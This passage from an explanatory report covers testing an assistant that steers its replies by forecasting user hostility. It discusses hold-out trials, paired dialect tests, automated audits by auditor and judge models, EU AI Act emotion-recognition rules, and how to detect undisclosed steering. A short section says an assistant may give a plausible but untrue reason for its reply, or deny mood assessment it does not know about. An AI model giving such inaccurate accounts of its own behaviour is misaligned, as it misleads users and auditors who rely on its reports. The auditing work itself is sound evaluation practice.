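Whether a developer can justify withholding a step in a trial depends on the step, though. There is no good reason to withhold a careful rereading of the user's first message, which helps everyone. It would also be wrong to let a conversation containing threats of violence continue for the sake of an experiment. In a group chat, withholding a useful step may lead to a colleague being insulted, so the trial can end on weaker evidence that the step works.

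A developer who might end a trial early should decide beforehand when to check the results and what result would end it. Someone who checks every day and stops at the first statistically significant difference will often find one that isn't real.

The developer can also withhold the step from fewer people, but the test then takes longer. If only one triggered conversation in ten goes without the step, detecting the fall from 1.0% to 0.8% takes about 21,000 conversations without it and 190,000 with it. Keeping a small hold-out permanently also gives the developer unsteered conversations for checking the forecasts after each change to the assistant.

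Users should know that such tests happen. The company can tell everyone that it compares different ways of replying and let them opt out. Announcing the test in the middle of a tense conversation would change how the user reacts.

### Fewer insults, less help

A trial that counts only hostile messages can reward an assistant for driving people away. In this invented example, 1,000 tense conversations go without steering and 1,000 get it:

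| | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Turned hostile | 100 | 60 |
| Stayed civil, problem solved | 700 | 650 |
| Stayed civil, user left without a solution | 200 | 290 |

Hostility falls by 40%, but 50 fewer people get civil help that works, and 90 more leave quietly with a broken script, some perhaps because they saw no point in complaining. A company that measured only hostility would see an excellent result. People who leave after the second message also have fewer chances to write an insult, so short conversations look peaceful whatever the user thinks of them. This is a serious possibility for any step that corrects the user's manner, because Huang found that real users tend to leave after a challenge.

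The developer therefore needs to track several outcomes:

- *Whether the assistant solved the problem.* With the script, a program can check whether it runs and adds up the right months. With the landlord, the test is whether the deposit came back, which the assistant may never learn.
- *Whether the user left.* Leaving after "ok that works" is a success, while leaving after a lecture probably isn't.
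- *What happened to the complaint.* A user may stop mentioning the date format because the assistant fixed it or because they gave up. Readers can tell these apart by checking whether the last version of the script handles the dates correctly.
- *How the user sees the exchange later.* A short question the next day could ask whether they got what they needed and whether the assistant treated them fairly.

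If 30% of the unsteered users answer that question and only 20% of the steered ones do, the two groups' average ratings aren't comparable, and the steered group's lower response rate is itself a bad sign.

Measuring more outcomes also raises the chance of a false positive. If steering makes no difference and a developer tests 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 64%. It is better to name one main outcome in advance. A good choice would be the share of conversations in which the assistant solved the problem and nobody was attacked. The other measures can then help explain the result.

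### The same request in different words

A hold-out measures the average effect of steering, so it can miss that some people are treated worse because the forecaster misclassifies their usual way of writing as hostile. Paired tests can detect this. The tester writes several versions of one request, varying only the dialect, bluntness or language, and compares the replies.

One version of the broken-script conversation might end with "third time. did you even read what I sent?" and another with "Sorry to trouble you again, but it still crashes. Could you check my first message?" Both versions have to point back to the first message, because if only the blunt one did, a better reply to the blunt user could reflect that extra information. People who speak a dialect should write the versions in that dialect, since a word-for-word conversion may not sound like a real speaker.

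Correctness is the easiest to compare, because the tester can run the scripts. When comparing length, counting useful points as well as words helps, since a reply can get shorter by dropping either a greeting or a warning about a second bug. Raters can judge the tone, but they should see only the reply, so that their opinion of the user's manners doesn't affect the score.

Some differences are harmless. A terse user may prefer a terse answer, and someone who writes in Spanish should get a reply in Spanish. But no user wants errors, such as a script that adds up the wrong months.

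To find out whether the steering is responsible, the tester runs the same pairs with the steering switched off. The numbers here are invented:

| Correct scripts | Polite version | Blunt version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering off | 89% | 88% | 1 point |
| Steering on | 90% | 84% | 6 points |

The steering accounts for five of the six points. Someone who looked only at polite users would have concluded that the steering slightly improved the scripts.

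Replies vary from one run to the next, so a single pair is weak evidence. Distinguishing 90% from 84% takes about 500 replies to each version, and they should come from many different requests, because 500 replies to the same script mostly show how the assistant handles that script. Measuring how much of a gap the steering causes takes even more replies, because it requires comparing the gap with steering to the gap without it. The advantage of paired tests over studying real logs is that the company can look for unequal treatment without recording anyone's ethnicity, native language or diagnosis.

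### Automated audits

Writing long conversations by hand is slow, so developers increasingly have one model test another. Soligo and colleagues used two versions of this approach to study distress in Gemma and other models. In the scripted version, the model's answers received fixed replies that were neutral, disappointed, sarcastic or aggressive ("WRONG! This is pathetic."). The open-ended version used Petri, a framework in which an auditor model talks to the model under test and adapts to its answers. The auditor, a Claude Sonnet model, tried to draw out negative emotions with dismissive remarks and threats. A Claude Opus model then scored each conversation for anger, fear, depression and frustration.

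Scripts make it easy to compare two models or two versions of one, while an adaptive auditor is more likely to find something nobody thought to script. Either kind of audit needs several turns. When Soligo and colleagues started from ordinary user requests and kept rejecting the answers, no model showed high frustration before its third reply, so a single-message test would have missed the frustration.

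Their audit measured the model's own displays of emotion, so an audit of steering would need different instructions. The auditor could play a user who is blunt but never insulting, reject several fixes, and then ask for something unrelated, such as a chart. The judge would look for lectures, missing information, needless apologies and a guarded tone, and would compare the conversation with one where the same user is cheerful.

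The judge needs checking too. In the scripted tests, Soligo and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rescore 260 replies that a Claude model had scored for frustration from 0 to 10. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.79 and were within one point of each other for 78% of the replies. That is good agreement, but two models can miss the same things, and a guarded tone is harder to recognise than a reply in capital letters about breaking down. Frustrated people should also score some of the conversations.

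Automated audits are good at finding faults, but they give poor estimates of how often real users encounter those faults, because an auditor model has the same weaknesses as other simulated users.

### Finding steering that nobody disclosed

An outside auditor usually has no access to the forecaster and may not know that it exists. The auditor can look for it by writing ten versions of a complaint, from very mild to very blunt, and sending each one many times. If the assistant is only responding to the wording, its replies will probably change gradually. If they stay the same up to the sixth version and become much shorter at the seventh, the assistant may be acting on a threshold.

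The auditor can also plant a second bug in the script and check whether the assistant mentions it as often to a blunt user as to a polite one. Another test is to add a friendly message and a new request to a tense conversation, then compare the answer with the answer to the same request in a conversation that was never tense. A worse answer after the tense conversation would suggest that the earlier remark is still reducing the quality of the assistant's help.

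These tests can show that the assistant treats people differently, but they can't prove that a forecast of hostility is the cause. The model may have learned from human writing that curt questions get curt answers. The cause hardly matters to the user, since the assistant doesn't mention the second bug either way. But it does matter for deciding what to repair, and finding it requires access to the system itself. The company can switch off a separate forecaster, or go back to a version of the model without the trained habit, and see whether the difference disappears.

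Asking the assistant for its reasons is much easier but much less reliable. If a separate program picked the guarded tone and the score never appeared in the assistant's input, the assistant has no access to the real reason. It can still produce a plausible one, such as "I kept it short because you seemed to be in a hurry". Even when the assistant makes the judgment itself, its explanation may not match its internal processing, as with Luo and colleagues' voice models.

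An assistant's explanation of its reply can still be tested. If it says it kept the reply short because the user seemed hurried, an auditor can remove every sign of hurry from the conversation and run it again. If the reply is just as short, hurry wasn't the reason. The auditor should test denials too, because an assistant's statement that "I don't assess users' moods" is no evidence that the company doesn't assess them.

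### Records that users can see

All these checks depend on records. For each trigger, the company should store the forecast, the threshold, the versions of the forecaster and the assistant, and the step taken. It should also store whether the program withheld the step at random and how the conversation ended. Without the versions, nobody can tell whether a change in the results came from the steering or from a new model.

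The result is a file of guesses about people's tempers, many of which will be wrong. The company should store it separately from users' profiles and the assistant's memory, restrict access to the people who run the checks, and delete individual entries once it has the totals. It shouldn't use the file to decide who gets a refund or a warning.

Tran and colleagues recommend telling users about forecasts in advance and again when a forecast affects them. To do the second, an assistant could mark the affected reply with a small icon that users can open to see what the assistant changed and why ("shorter reply, after three failed fixes"). It could also give the forecast's score to anyone who asks.

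The user also needs a way to object. A button could make the assistant answer again without the steering step and send the case to a human reviewer. If the reviewer agrees with the user, the company should correct the record and keep the case as an example of a false alarm. The number of objections will be a poor estimate of the number of mistakes, because most people won't open the sign. But a cluster of objections from people who write in one dialect would be a good reason to run paired tests on that dialect.

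### What EU law covers

The European Union's AI Act regulates emotion recognition, and whether its rules apply to a hostility forecaster depends on what data the forecaster uses. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which means data about their bodies or physical behaviour. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* treat a person's voice and typing rhythm as biometric, but not the content of written text.

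These rules therefore don't seem to cover a forecaster that reads only what users type, but they do cover one that also measures how users press the keys. They also cover a voice assistant that infers anger from someone's tone of voice, but probably not one that converts speech to text and analyses only the words, though the guidelines don't discuss that case.

Calling the output a forecast doesn't stop it from counting as emotion recognition. The Commission counts a system as emotion recognition if it infers from voice or gestures that a student is furious and about to become violent, or if it detects an "angry attitude". Detecting a raised voice counts only if the system uses it to infer an emotion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* criticises the Commission's guidelines for leaving it unclear whether detecting a mood counts.

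| Rule on emotion recognition | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that such a system is operating | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems, which include all emotion recognition outside the ban | 2 December 2027 |

The last date is later than originally planned. Lawmakers delayed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the duty to inform people mostly kept its original date.

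The ban still allows an assistant to read the shared channel of the three colleagues planning a product launch and predict a quarrel from the text. But the Commission lists systems that monitor a work team's emotional tone from the voices and images in its video calls as prohibited. It mentions preventing conflict as a typical purpose of such systems, so that purpose doesn't exempt them. The Commission also interprets "workplace" to include virtual spaces, so a voice assistant that infers a programmer's frustration during working hours may be illegal, although the guidelines don't give that example.

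A call centre is allowed to track anger in its customers, for instance to help staff cope with them, but not in its employees. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) class tracking customers' anger as high-risk. One of their examples is a system that detects anger in a caller's voice and uses it to decide when to hand the call to a human agent.

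Under guidelines that the European Commission (2026) published in July, the organisation using the system must clearly tell people about it, no later than when they first encounter it. This applies even if the system only analyses recordings afterwards, so a company that silently tests a voice forecaster on old customer calls has to tell the customers. The AI Act doesn't require the company to explain why it runs the system, but data protection law has its own rules on what the company must tell people.

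The emotion recognition rules apply based on the type of data, regardless of the effect on the user. A voice system that transfers an angry caller to a human sooner requires a notice, but a text forecaster that makes an assistant guarded with a civil user does not. Data protection law still applies to both. But companies can currently choose whether to adopt most of the checks on a text-based assistant, including the random hold-out and the button for objecting.
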